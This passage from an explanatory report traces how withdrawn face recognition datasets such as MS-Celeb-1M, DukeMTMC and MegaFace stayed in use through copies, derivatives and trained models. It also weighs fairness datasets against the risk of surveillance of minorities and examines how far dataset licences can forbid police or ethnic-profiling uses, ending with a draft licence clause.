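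Harvey also notes that Huawei had trained face recognition on MS-Celeb-1M, and mentions a system for tracking foreign journalists that Huawei and Neusoft were building for Chinese authorities, according to documents IPVM found in 2021. Huawei used the dataset in a 2018 research paper, and nothing published connects that paper to the tracking system.

University of Washington researchers made MegaFace from 3.3 million Flickr photographs of about 672,000 people. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to apply for it, so the applications are another kind of record of who sought it. A *New York Times* reporter uncovered them through a public records request. The applicants included the Turkish and Danish police, and Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) also lists Europol, Hikvision, SenseNets, a military academy in Bucharest and the founder of Clearview AI.

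Harvey would probably have found few of these by reading papers, which suggests that his counts for the other datasets are missing similar users. The requests show who wanted the images but may overstate use, because an applicant may have opened the files once and never trained anything. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the research challenge was over and that maintaining the platform would be too burdensome.

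The records show that several companies selling surveillance technology to Chinese police used American datasets to develop or test the kind of software they sold. They do not show that any of these images helped build a particular system in Xinjiang, and a company could have reached the same results with another benchmark. But the datasets' creators gave these companies free data and had no way to refuse them afterwards.

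### Use after withdrawal

Researchers kept using DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M after both went offline in April 2019. Peng and colleagues compiled papers that cited either dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild, or a known derivative of one of the three, and read a sample of 946 to find out which had used the data. The sample included about 20 percent of the papers they had found for the two withdrawn datasets. In the sampled papers from 2020, they counted 73 uses of DukeMTMC data and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M data.

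Scaled up from the sample, that makes about 365 and 270 uses in a single year. The true numbers are probably higher, because there is no systematic way to find every derivative. Few researchers were using the original files any more:

| What researchers used in the sampled 2020 papers | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| A derivative dataset | 72 | 17 |
| A model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

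Harvey would not have counted the 26 papers in the last row, since their authors never needed the images.

A 2020 paper does not prove that anyone ignored the withdrawal, because the research may have begun, or the paper may have been under review, before the dataset was withdrawn. The sample also cannot show how much use there would have been if both datasets had stayed online, so withdrawal may have prevented some. In an earlier count for DukeMTMC alone, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan's *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down* found at least 135 papers published after the takedown that used the data, at least 116 of them through derivatives.

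Some people certainly knew about the withdrawals. Peng and colleagues found five Reddit posts from people looking for one of the two datasets after it was withdrawn. One student needed DukeMTMC for a thesis and felt stuck without it. Another poster mentioned that the dataset had been discontinued after a privacy investigation and asked where else to download it.

### Why the images stayed in circulation

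Anyone who had downloaded a dataset could put it back online. In June 2019 MS-Celeb-1M appeared on Academic Torrents, a site for sharing research files. People who download a file there also pass parts of it on to others, so shutting down one computer does not stop the sharing. By 10 June people had downloaded the files 44 times and were sharing copies from at least nine countries. Harvey later reported hundreds of downloads.

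Derivatives were even more important, because researchers often preferred them. The original DukeMTMC was hours of video, while DukeMTMC-ReID contained cropped pictures of pedestrians, ready for testing re-identification software. Its makers seem to have produced it automatically from boxes the Duke team had drawn around people. It accounted for 63 of the 73 uses in the 2020 sample. It was still available for download when Peng and colleagues looked, so closing Duke's website did not stop researchers from getting it.

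MS-Celeb-1M also stayed in use after Microsoft took it down. Six months later, in October 2019, Imperial College London and a face recognition project called InsightFace held a contest at a major computer vision conference and gave entrants cropped faces from the dataset. The Chinese companies Huawei and DeepGlint put up prizes of $5,000 and $3,000.

Of the 41 derivatives that Peng and colleagues examined, 21 enabled a new application that could raise ethical concerns. One MS-Celeb-1M derivative, Racial Faces in the Wild, is a benchmark for measuring racial bias. To label the faces by race, its creators uploaded MS-Celeb-1M pictures to Face++, an online service run by Megvii, and used the race scores it returned to sort people into four groups. The benchmark's racial categories therefore came from the company whose software had passed a "Uyghur alert" test. Harvey thinks the uploads may also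 have given Megvii another copy of the faces.

Trained models work without the original pictures, so they spread even more easily. Of the 21 repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 still offered them after the dataset was withdrawn. Someone who downloads one of these models may not know which faces it was trained on.

The creators also said too little about why they had withdrawn the data. Microsoft said that "the research challenge is over" and, in another statement, that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes (Fortune, 2019). Microsoft didn't tell researchers in either statement to stop using the images. Tomasi admitted breaching ethics rules, but his apology appeared in the student newspaper, and visitors to the dataset's web address saw only an error. Even researchers at Microsoft used MS-Celeb-1M in a paper in November 2019, and they posted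 a smaller version of the dataset online.

The lack of an official explanation gave other researchers an easy excuse to keep using a dataset after its website disappeared. The site might have gone down because the people pictured had been wronged, or only because a professor had changed universities and stopped paying for a server. Reviewers who wanted to object to a paper had no official statement to cite.

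### Still in use in 2026

Seven years after the first withdrawals, the images are still reaching new datasets. In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for software that alters faces to prevent identification. They merged MegaFace with WebFace42M, Glint360K and MS1MV2, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, to get nearly 70 million images. They then grouped people by gender and ethnicity, chose similar numbers from each group, and are releasing the resulting 99,928 images of 2,069 people for others to use.

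The project is meant to protect privacy, and Wei and colleagues left labels for ethnicity and other attributes out of the benchmark. But the benchmark is a new derivative of two withdrawn datasets, MegaFace and MS-Celeb-1M. If it becomes popular, future users will cite Wei and colleagues and may never come across the names of the original datasets.

Images from withdrawn datasets remain in use through other datasets built from them. *FunFace* (Babnik, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to train face recognition for poor images. Two of its most difficult benchmarks are SurvFace, which includes faces from the Duke footage, and TinyFace, which comes from MegaFace. Images of students walking to class in 2014 are therefore probably still used to measure how well software works in what Babnik and colleagues call "difficult security and surveillance scenarios".

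WebFace42M, a newer and much larger training set, has about 42 million images of two million people. Its creators selected the images from an even bigger collection scraped from the web. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, downloaded it from the official website in December 2024. By June 2025 the download page no longer worked, and the address now leads to a domain registrar's placeholder page. Dai and colleagues mention no announcement or explanation. It is unclear whether the creators withdrew the dataset on purpose or just let the site lapse, but people still use existing copies and models trained on parts of it.

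Dai and colleagues checked how many people in common test sets are also in WebFace42M, because models do better on people who are in their training data. They used a model trained on a different dataset to compute an embedding from one picture of each person in WebFace42M, then found the closest match to each person in the test sets. They counted a match only if it was closer than 99.9 percent of the matches for people they knew were not in WebFace42M.

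By this standard, 88.6 percent of the 93,431 people in MS1MV3, another derivative of MS-Celeb-1M, were also in WebFace42M. The real share may be lower, because when a person checked a sample of matches for a different test set, about 69 percent of those clear enough to judge were correct. Still, a large overlap is to be expected, because WebFace's list of names came partly from MS-Celeb-1M.

A list of names can therefore spread a dataset even if no one shares its images. Years earlier, researchers at a SenseTime laboratory in Hong Kong had similarly searched for names from Microsoft's list and gathered about seven million images of 285,000 more people. If everyone deleted MS-Celeb-1M and all its derivatives, most of the people in it would probably still appear in WebFace42M.

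### What would make a withdrawal work better

A creator who withdraws a dataset can start by clearly telling people to stop using it. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images, a general image dataset with offensive labels, they asked others not to use it and to delete any copies. They posted the request on the dataset's website, where people looking for a download would see it. Peng and colleagues consider this a better model than the silence over MS-Celeb-1M, but they did not count how many researchers kept using Tiny Images, so the request's success is unproven.

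A notice also has to stay where people can find it. A persistent identifier, such as the DOI that most academic papers have, leads to a permanent record even if the files move or disappear. None of the 38 datasets that Peng and colleagues studied had one. Stanford's library did give Brainwash a permanent page. The page still lists the title, author and date of Stewart's *Brainwash dataset* (2015), and it includes a note that the depositor asked for the data's removal, but it doesn't give the reason.

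Identifiers would also make it easier to find out who is using which dataset. Only six of 60 sampled papers gave a web address or other way to reach the dataset they used. In 42 of 446 cases, Peng and colleagues could not tell which dataset the researchers meant, or whether they had used one at all. Some papers, for example, name DukeMTMC and cite the Duke team's paper, but give numbers that match DukeMTMC-ReID.

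Public lists of deprecated datasets (ones people should no longer use) would save each reviewer from investigating a dataset's history alone. To be much help, they would have to include derivatives. A reviewer who looked up SurvFace would need to learn about the Duke students, and one who looked up MS1MV3 would need to learn about the withdrawn Microsoft collection. Somebody would have to find these connections and keep adding new ones, and creators have told Peng and colleagues that even making a dataset earns them too little credit. An independent organisation could do the work, but *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) points out that it would struggle to find funding, since universities mainly reward new results.

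Conferences have more power than dataset creators over researchers who already hold a copy, because careers in the field depend on publication. In 2021, Peng and colleagues recommended that conferences require researchers to name the datasets used in every paper, justify the choice, and confirm that they followed the terms of use and checked whether the datasets had been withdrawn. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, already had ethics guidelines on dataset use at the time.

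In their ethics statement, Dai and colleagues write that their datasets, "to our knowledge, have not been withdrawn". This may be literally true, but one of the datasets, MS1MV3 from the 2019 contest, was derived from MS-Celeb-1M, which was withdrawn. A conference that wants withdrawals to have an effect would therefore need more than a box to tick. It would also have to ask whether datasets were derived from withdrawn ones. It could make exceptions for research that examines the harm done by a withdrawn dataset, as long as the authors explain why they need it.

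These measures work mainly on people who publish and care about their reputation. A contractor that downloaded MegaFace in 2017 is not bound by conference rules. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations do not address malicious users or use outside research. Conference rules could still slow the production of new derivatives and free models that such a contractor might download.

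### The case for keeping a copy

Deleting a dataset also destroys evidence. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the artist Trevor Paglen argued in 2019 that if a dataset has shaped systems people meet in everyday life, researchers need to be able to study what is in it. Paglen had a personal stake, since his name was on Microsoft's list of a million people.

The WebFace42M study supports them. Dai and colleagues took a model trained on that dataset and tested it on the usual mix of people from MS1MV3. At the strictest setting, it missed 1.38 percent of true matches. When they removed the people who also appeared in the training data, it missed 19.14 percent. An agency that trusted the lower figure would badly overestimate how well the software works on people it wasn't trained on. Dai and colleagues could discover this only because they had downloaded WebFace42M while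 the official files were still available. Other groups can no longer get those files to check the result, just as outsiders can no longer check the dates of the Dalian photographs.

A library or other trusted body could keep one sealed copy of a withdrawn dataset and let approved auditors run tests on it without taking the images away. The dataset's description, licence, history and known derivatives could stay public. Crawford and Paglen called for arrangements that would allow study without continuing the harm, but left the details to future work. The archive would also hold the faces of people who might prefer to have their images deleted. The Duke posters said the university would erase the data of anyone who asked, but it cannot erase the copies that other people downloaded.

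## Does adding more minority faces to datasets protect those minorities or expose them?

Adding more faces from a minority to a dataset can reduce the recognition errors that lead police to stop or arrest the wrong people, but it can also make the group easier to track. Since 2018, researchers have built several datasets to make face software fairer, and some of these would be much more useful than others for tracking a minority.

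### The case for more faces

Tests with the benchmark Racial Faces in the Wild, made from MS-Celeb-1M, show how uneven the errors can be. *Racial Faces in-the-Wild*, a 2018 paper by Wang, Deng and colleagues in Beijing, used it to test whether four commercial services could tell if two pictures showed the same person. The pairs were difficult because they showed either two strangers who looked alike or one person who looked different in each picture. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, using the paper's group names.

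| Service | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12.4 | 17.2 | 20.3 | 24.2 |
| Amazon | 9.6 | 12.8 | 15.1 | 13.7 |
| Baidu | 10.9 | 13.5 | 9.7 | 22.0 |
| Face++ (Megvii) | 6.1 | 11.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

On average the services made almost twice as many errors on African faces as on Caucasian ones. They would make fewer errors overall on ordinary photographs, so the differences between groups matter more here than the totals.

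The two Chinese services were much better on Asian faces than on Indian or African ones, while the two American services were not. *CASIA-Face-Africa* (2021), which introduces a database of African faces for studying racial bias, describes the same pattern in earlier research, where Western algorithms did better on Caucasian faces and Asian algorithms did better on Asian faces. The companies had presumably trained on different mixes of people. In MS-Celeb-1M, 76 percent of the faces are Caucasian and under 3 percent are Indian.

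These errors can link innocent people to crimes. Raji and Fried mention a test in which Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of the US Congress to mugshots, and another a year later in which it falsely matched 27 athletes, mostly from minorities.

Going back to human judgement would not necessarily reduce bias. In *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition*, Dooley, Downing and colleagues (2021) gave the same questions to 545 people and several algorithms. The people and the academic algorithms did worse on women and on people with darker skin, by similar amounts. Commercial services were so accurate that the researchers could not measure a major gap. That suggests better software can almost close the gap on clear pictures of celebrities, though faces are harder to recognise in street camera footage.

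Developers also need faces to test whether a gap exists. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes their poor options: scraped datasets that carry legal and ethical risks, small datasets collected with consent, private data that outsiders cannot inspect, withdrawn datasets that still circulate, or not testing at all. The paper's argument is actually about errors in recognising people, unlike Wiley's defence of the Dalian paper.

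### The case against

Harvey points out in *Origins and Endpoints* that making a dataset more diverse can reduce bias but doesn't resolve whether the people in it agreed to be included. Members of a minority may be harmed first when researchers take their pictures without asking, and again when an agency uses the improved software to track them. Xiang and colleagues favour better fairness data, but they warn that collecting more training faces can worsen the "hypervisibility" of marginalised groups, meaning that these groups are already watched too closely.

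Adding faces is not always the right remedy either. Xiang and colleagues found that three face recognition models were less accurate for people who use the pronouns she and her, and traced the difference to greater variety in their hairstyles. They suggest that developers could make a model less sensitive to changes in hair instead of collecting more faces. Wang and colleagues trained a model on a racially balanced set and still found gaps in accuracy between races. They concluded that some races are inherently harder to recognise, but differences in lighting or photo quality might produce the same result.

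Khan and Fu showed that the labels in fairness datasets can also train ethnicity classifiers. *FairFace* (2019) introduced a dataset balanced across seven racial groups, with separate categories for Latino, Middle Eastern, East Asian and Southeast Asian people. Models trained on it gave more consistent results across races. Other researchers have since used one of these models to estimate people's ethnicity. Harvey lists several datasets that used Flickr photographs for ethnic profiling, including two for research that tried to guess from a face where in the world the picture was taken.

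A large face dataset can still be misused after the names are removed. Wang and colleagues developed a method that learns from unlabelled pictures to reduce errors on under-represented groups. The software computes an embedding for each face, clusters faces whose embeddings are close together, treats each cluster as one person and then trains on the clusters. An agency with thousands of anonymous street images of one minority could try the same method.

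The fairness argument for adding minority faces and the argument against it conflict less than they first seem to. Adding these faces is easiest to justify in test data, where relatively few can reveal errors, and hardest to justify in large training sets or with detailed ethnic labels. Testing for fairness still won't protect people whom an agency has listed only because they belong to a minority.

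### How fairness datasets got their faces and labels

Wang and colleagues took all the images for the Racial Faces in the Wild benchmark from MS-Celeb-1M, so they did not ask the people pictured. They write that they selected Asians and Indians by nationality, using an online database of celebrities, and they used the Face++ software only for Caucasians and Africans, although Harvey describes it as having sorted all four racial groups. For Caucasians and Africans, they kept a person only if Face++ assigned most of that person's pictures to the same race, and they checked some uncertain images by hand. The benchmark therefore leaves out many people whose pictures the software did not consistently assign to one race, although these people may also face unusual errors.

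The benchmark came out a few months before Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, describes another reuse of that dataset. Researchers inferred celebrities' gender and nationality from their biographies, then used nationality to add a race-related label to 20,000 images.

IBM made Diversity in Faces in the hope of reducing bias in commercial face recognition. The dataset has about a million faces from Flickr, drawn from the same collection of Creative Commons pictures as MegaFace. Its labels include skin colour as predicted by software. Some of the people pictured later sued. Xiang and colleagues say many dataset developers wrongly assume that a Creative Commons licence settles the question of privacy. The photographer usually chooses that licence, and may never have asked the person in the picture.

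Sony took a different approach with its Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), released in November 2025. Alice Xiang, Sony Group's head of AI governance, led the project, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). The dataset has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Everyone identifiable in it signed a consent form, and participants described their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone. Sony required its suppliers to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was 12 times that.

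The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that users may test systems with the data but may train on it only to develop tools that detect or reduce bias. Users may not try to identify the people or infer traits such as their race or religion. They also may not use the images to test law enforcement tools or software that sorts people into groups by their faces.

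The ban on law enforcement tools stops a surveillance company from using the dataset to improve its product, but it also stops an independent auditor from using it to check whether a police system makes more errors on Black people. Police systems are among those where such errors do the most damage.

Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then has to replace their images and tell everyone who downloaded the dataset to delete the old version. It keeps a record of downloaders for this purpose, but DukeMTMC's creators had no such record. Withdrawal cannot undo papers or software already made with the images. In its *Website Terms of Use* (2026), Sony ended all earlier licences in October 2026 and told users to delete their copies. People who still want the data must now get it under a new licence from Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform.

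Requiring consent also limited who could take part. Sony excluded residents of mainland China, of countries under US sanctions and of four American states, presumably for legal reasons, and participants had to pass an English test. Uyghurs living in Xinjiang therefore could not join. People with African or Asian ancestry are still well represented, and nearly 45 percent of the images come from Africa.

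For the Brazilian benchmark UFPR-PEs, Diano and colleagues collected 10,811 public videos of 5,103 elected politicians. They relied on public records, including the politicians' own declarations of race or colour, instead of asking each person. They blurred bystanders' faces and offer the dataset only on request, for academic work. A university ethics committee approved the project. The people pictured in the paper gave written consent, but the researchers do not report asking the other politicians.

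These labels avoid guessing someone's race from a picture. On the hardest frames, the model did best on white politicians and worst on those who had declared themselves yellow (the census term for people of East Asian origin) or indigenous. Hard frames were defined as those that matched the person's portrait poorly, so low accuracy on them is partly built in. In a different test, where the right person might not be in the gallery, accuracy was highest for indigenous politicians. Which group a system serves worst can therefore depend on the test, even within one benchmark.

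### CloudWalk's interest in Zimbabwean faces

CloudWalk, which supplied face recognition to Chinese police, wanted African faces for commercial reasons. In 2018 it signed an agreement with Zimbabwe's government. According to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, the deal covered financial services, security at airports and at railway and bus stations, and a national face database. The media freedom organisation MISA Zimbabwe complained in its *Digest* (2018) that details of the country's new agreements with China were sketchy.

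CloudWalk's chief executive said that software for Black faces differed considerably from software for Asian faces, because the faces differ in structure as well as colour, and that improving it depended on having enough data. Quartz's *China is exporting facial recognition software to Africa, expanding its vast database* reported that Zimbabwe would share millions of faces. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) suggested that the project could put CloudWalk ahead of American and European developers in recognising people of other ethnicities.

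CloudWalk received Zimbabwe's face data slowly, and may not have received all of it. In May 2018 it was still training on pictures it had collected itself while it waited for the government's database, according to Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages*. Four years later, Biometric Update's *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* said the company was getting closer to a database of all registered voters, though the headline implied that it already had their faces. There appears to be no published test of whether these faces improved CloudWalk's software.

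Better software could have spared some Zimbabweans a false match at an airport. But the government would also have gained a national database of faces to search, and the faces could have helped CloudWalk sell more accurate surveillance to other countries. People who registered to vote had not agreed to these uses.

### Keeping the benefit while giving less to a tracker

A creator can release faces only for testing, which takes far fewer pictures than training. Racial Faces in the Wild has about 10,000 images of 3,000 people in each racial group. Comparing every image in a group with every other gives

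10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 ≈ 50 million pairs.

If software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in 100,000, a tester will see roughly 500 false matches, which should be enough to compare groups usefully. BUPT-GlobalFace, a dataset made to study how the racial mix of training data affects errors, has 2 million images of 38,000 people, or about 50 per person, compared with about three per person in Racial Faces in the Wild.

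FHIBE would add very little to a tracker's recognition model, because it has only about a thousandth as many people as WebFace42M. It could be slightly more useful for building an ethnicity classifier, because its labels divide people into 20 ancestry subregions. But each subregion has only about 100 people on average, far fewer than Healy estimates a working detector needs, and is too broad to single out Uyghurs.

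A ban on training also limits research, because a developer who finds a gap can't use the same faces to train a better recognition model. She may turn to scraped pictures instead. Anyone who has the files can also break the ban unnoticed. Sony's exception for tools that reduce bias is open to interpretation, since a company might describe its new recognition model as one.

Limiting the number of images per person makes a dataset less useful for training. Sony AI's *Data Card* for FHIBE gives a maximum of ten, and the average is about six. Two pictures are enough to test whether software recognises someone, but testing how well it copes with ageing or unusual angles takes more. FHIBE's pictures also tend to show people near the camera and in the centre of the frame. Many models scored better on it than on scraped datasets, so a good score may not predict how well a model would work with a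 street camera. UFPR-PEs has more realistic images, with over 100 video frames per politician, but it would also give anyone trying to track these people more material on each of them.

A creator can also hold back sensitive labels. Sony asked people about disability, pregnancy, height and weight but published only overall figures for these, though it released each person's ancestry, skin tone and pronouns. A more cautious creator could keep ethnic labels on its own server, let researchers submit their systems' answers and send back error rates for each group. Researchers would find it much harder to discover why errors happen, however. Xiang and colleagues could connect errors on pictures of women to hairstyles because they had detailed labels for each picture. Holding back labels would also do little to protect the politicians in UFPR-PEs, because their race declarations come from public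 records.

Some researchers record visible features instead of ethnicity. Dooley and colleagues had eight people rate the skin type of 2,545 celebrities on a six-point scale and used the most common rating. Skin type alone would probably not help police much to separate Uyghurs from Han Chinese, but researchers also could not use it to check whether software makes more errors on Uyghurs. Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups when they combined skin tone with ancestry than when they used either alone, so a dataset without ancestry can hide some of these gaps.

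Another approach is to avoid categories altogether. For *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed people three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two. They collected 638,180 answers about 4,921 faces. They then trained a model to give each face an embedding that predicts these choices. For faces *i*, *j* and *k*, the basic formula for the chance that someone picks *k* is

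P(k) = e^s(i,j) ÷ (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

where *s* is the similarity of two faces according to the model. The more alike *i* and *j* are, the more likely people are to pick *k* as the odd one out. Researchers can use the resulting embeddings to compare how varied two datasets are without assigning anyone to a race.

The model needed 22 dimensions to describe the faces, and some of them matched the categories "black", "white", "east asian" and "south asian", although nobody had given it those labels in training. Andrews and colleagues also showed that the dimensions can be used to classify faces. Their method avoids the need to publish a list of who belongs to which group, but the pictures still contain that information. It also took about 130 human judgements for every face in the set. A regulator investigating discrimination would still want to know the error rate for each ethnic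 group.

A creator could also give the group a say before collecting anything. Individual consent, even as careful as Sony's, covers only the people who sign, but a model trained or improved with their faces also works on other members of the group, who had no chance to refuse. A community organisation could help decide which labels are too dangerous, who may use the data and whether to collect it at all.

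Getting a group's consent would take time, and it's often unclear who can speak for the group. Zimbabwe's government acted for its citizens without asking them, and Uyghurs in Xinjiang could not safely oppose a project that their government supported. Members may also disagree, because someone whom passport gates keep rejecting has more to gain from better software than someone hiding from the police. If a group refuses, researchers lose a way of measuring the errors its members face, while companies can keep selling software that nobody has tested on that group.

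## What can a dataset licence forbid, and can it be enforced?

A dataset's creator can write almost any ban into a licence, including a ban on use by the police. The ban has legal force only if the creator owns rights in the data or the user agreed to the terms, and a creator who scraped photographs from the web often owns few rights in them. Even a valid ban is hard to enforce, because creators seldom learn what users do with their copies. No creator of a face dataset appears to have sued anyone for breaking its licence.

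### What a licence rests on

Suppose the research group that copied the newspaper's picture of Leyla wants to keep the police from using its dataset. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) describes a licence as a contract in which the owner of a right lets others use it. The newspaper probably owns the copyright in the picture, and Leyla may have privacy rights, but the group has neither, so it cannot give or refuse permission to use the photograph itself.

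The group that compiles a dataset may have some copyright of its own, for instance in an original selection of pictures, but using a program to download every captioned photograph it finds involves no creative choices. The European Union also has a database right, which protects a substantial investment in collecting, checking or presenting data even if the work is not creative. The United States has no such right, and DukeMTMC, Brainwash, MS-Celeb-1M and MegaFace all came from American institutions.

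A group can use a contract to restrict how a dataset is used even if it doesn't own the rights to the files. It can give them only to people who promise not to use them for policing. Benjamin, Gagnon and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses*, treat data licences as contracts of this kind, which bind the person who agreed. Someone who finds the files on a file-sharing site has made no such promise, so the contract doesn't bind them. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that the terms for an AI model can likewise bind only people who deal with the company. They add that some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect, and they think copyright probably doesn't protect the numbers inside a trained model. Copyright does protect most scraped photographs,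 but it belongs to other people, not to the group that shares the dataset.

Some users may not need permission, because American law allows "fair use" of copyrighted works. Courts have disagreed about whether training AI counts as fair use. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 cases, against Meta and Ross Intelligence, that had opposite outcomes. Where training is fair use, a copyright licence cannot forbid it, though a contract might.

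Benjamin and colleagues warn that a licence cannot fix a dataset that breaches people's privacy, and they mention the dispute over IBM's use of Flickr photographs. A creator who sued a police contractor for breaching the licence on a dataset of scraped faces might have to justify in court having the photographs. Creators who arrange their own photography have more rights to license. The Duke team filmed the students itself and Sony paid for the pictures in FHIBE, so both had more such rights than Microsoft had with MS-Celeb-1M.

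### What the usual terms cover

Labeled Faces in the Wild came with no licence. In 2019 a disclaimer was added to its website against using the dataset to conclude that an algorithm is suitable for commercial purposes. Peng and colleagues note that the disclaimer has no legal weight, and found four commercial systems advertised with their scores on the dataset.

Creative Commons licences are standard public terms that people can attach to their own work. The loosest common version requires only credit. Andrews and colleagues took face images from FFHQ, a dataset they describe as having such a licence, and used software to estimate each person's ethnicity to pick a varied sample. A credit-only licence would not stop somebody from doing the same to build a police product.

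Some licences forbid commercial use, as DukeMTMC's did, but it isn't always clear what counts as commercial. Benjamin and colleagues ask whether the term covers basic research by a company's employee, or a university project that the university later patents. The bigger problem for surveillance is that a ban on commercial use doesn't cover the police. Peng and colleagues point out that government use is not "commercial" but can raise equal or greater ethical concerns.

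Some agreements allow only research. Microsoft let people use and modify MS-Celeb-1M for "the limited purpose of conducting non-commercial research" and prohibited them from passing on the dataset or its derivatives. It was unclear how these terms applied to a model trained on the dataset. A different data agreement, which Microsoft published with drafting comments, is clear on this point and places no restrictions on how people use the trained model.

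The *Montreal Data License (MDL)*, drafted by Benjamin and colleagues, replaces the word "use" with a list of rights that a dataset's creator can choose from. A creator worried about ethnic labels could let people view the data but not add labels to it. She can also allow benchmarking without letting anyone keep the trained model. Under the research right, people may train a model but may use it only to evaluate it. The "internal use" right is riskier, because the holder may use the model's results internally for any purpose, and a police force could do all its surveillance internally. The standard text also makes the rights permanent unless the creator says otherwise, so a creator who later withdraws the dataset could not end the rights of people who had kept to the terms.

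Behavioural-use clauses forbid specific uses, whoever the user is. The best-known examples are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares seven licences, mostly written for models, and sorts their bans into 22 kinds. One kind covers law enforcement, immigration and asylum processes. Another forbids inferring legally protected traits from personal information without consent, but only the licence for Meta's Llama 2 includes it. Two licences forbid "real time" remote biometric systems for law enforcement in public places, which probably leaves police free to search recorded footage.

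The table assumes that the user has agreed to the terms and that the creator had the right to set them.

| Terms | Police force | Company | Derivative dataset | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | No terms to break | No terms to break | No terms to break | No terms to break |
| Creative Commons, non-commercial | Free to use it | Barred from commercial use, with unclear limits | Ban still applies | Unclear |
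| Research only, as for MS-Celeb-1M | May do research, but not run a system | Non-commercial research only | May not pass it on | Unclear |
| Montreal Data License, research right only | May do research, but not run a system | Same | Only if the creator grants that right | May only evaluate it |
| Behavioural-use clause | Barred if the clause names policing | Barred from the named uses | Covered if the clause says so | Covered if the clause says so |

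### Terms tend to get lost

Peng and colleagues checked whether people who trained models on MS-Celeb-1M had passed on its terms. Of the 21 repositories they found on the code-sharing site GitHub, only three kept the non-commercial label. The other 18 offered their models under licences that allow commercial use. A company that sold a model it had trained on the dataset would clearly have broken Microsoft's terms, but it could have got almost the same result by downloading one of these models.

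Peng and colleagues read 14 online posts asking whether using such models was legal. One reply said that nearly everyone assumes a dataset's licence does not extend to models, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Representatives of Keras and PyTorch, two popular programming tools, said such use was generally all right but would not give an official answer. This evidence dates from 2021, and Peng and colleagues call it tentative and anecdotal.

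Later audits are far larger, although none is about faces in particular. For *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers collected the licence labels of about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. They then traced popular models into software on GitHub. When a dataset had a non-commercial licence, 20.7 percent of the models trained on it had one too. Peng's three out of 21 is 14 percent, so the small sample was not far off. From models to finished software, only 6.7 percent of non-commercial licences survived. If both rates held along one chain, a non-commercial term would reach the final software about 1.4 percent of the time:

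0.207 × 0.067 ≈ 0.014

Licences written for AI, which often contain behavioural-use clauses, were kept even less often, with only 0.4 percent carried over from model to software. Dropping a licence is not always a breach, because a model may not legally count as a derivative of its training data, and a program that fetches a model from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be distributing the model. Still, someone who obtains the finished software is very unlikely to see the original ban.

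The 2026 audit by Jewitt and colleagues found that 96.5 percent of 1,015 datasets labelled with common permissive licences did not include the licence text. Of the models trained on datasets with complete documents, 27.59 percent kept the required notice, though only about 23 datasets were complete enough to test. A missing text matters less for a familiar licence, which anyone can look up, than for a custom ban on ethnic surveillance. The terms of a custom ban appear only in its text, so the next user could not learn them from a label reading "other".

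### Drafting a clause against ethnic surveillance

A creator who wants to prevent the uses described in earlier sections could start from a draft like this one, which a lawyer would need to tighten:

1. You may not use the data to infer anyone's ethnicity, religion, migration status, gender identity or similar trait in order to watch, stop, detain or exclude people, or to build or test a product for that purpose.
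2. You may not use the data to identify or track people for a police, border, intelligence or military body, or to build or test a product for one. Independent researchers may test such a product for errors if they publish the results and keep the data from the agency and its suppliers.
3. These bans cover everything made from the data, including relabelled copies, lists of names, embeddings and trained models. You may pass these on only to people who have accepted this clause.
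4. If you break this clause, or learn that someone you supplied has broken it, you must tell us within 14 days. Whoever breaks it loses all rights to the data, must delete it and everything made from it, and must confirm this in writing.

The first kind of ban forbids using a dataset for certain purposes. Contractor and colleagues offer a sample clause for a text classifier that forbids any use "in connection with the identification of gender or race". For a face dataset, a clause that broad would stop researchers from measuring whether software makes more errors on Black people. A narrower ban could allow this research, but users could lie about their purpose.

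The second ban covers ordinary face recognition, which the first would miss. It is deliberately broad and would also stop police from using the data to help find missing people. A dataset's creator could add an exception for that, but each exception gives suppliers another way to claim that a banned use is allowed. The exception for independent testing lets auditors use the data, whereas FHIBE's terms shut them out along with police suppliers.

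The third part covers lists of names because other people built new datasets from Microsoft's. The last part borrows from Contractor and colleagues' model licence, which lets the creator demand that all copies be destroyed and that their destruction be certified in writing.

### Three people who want the data

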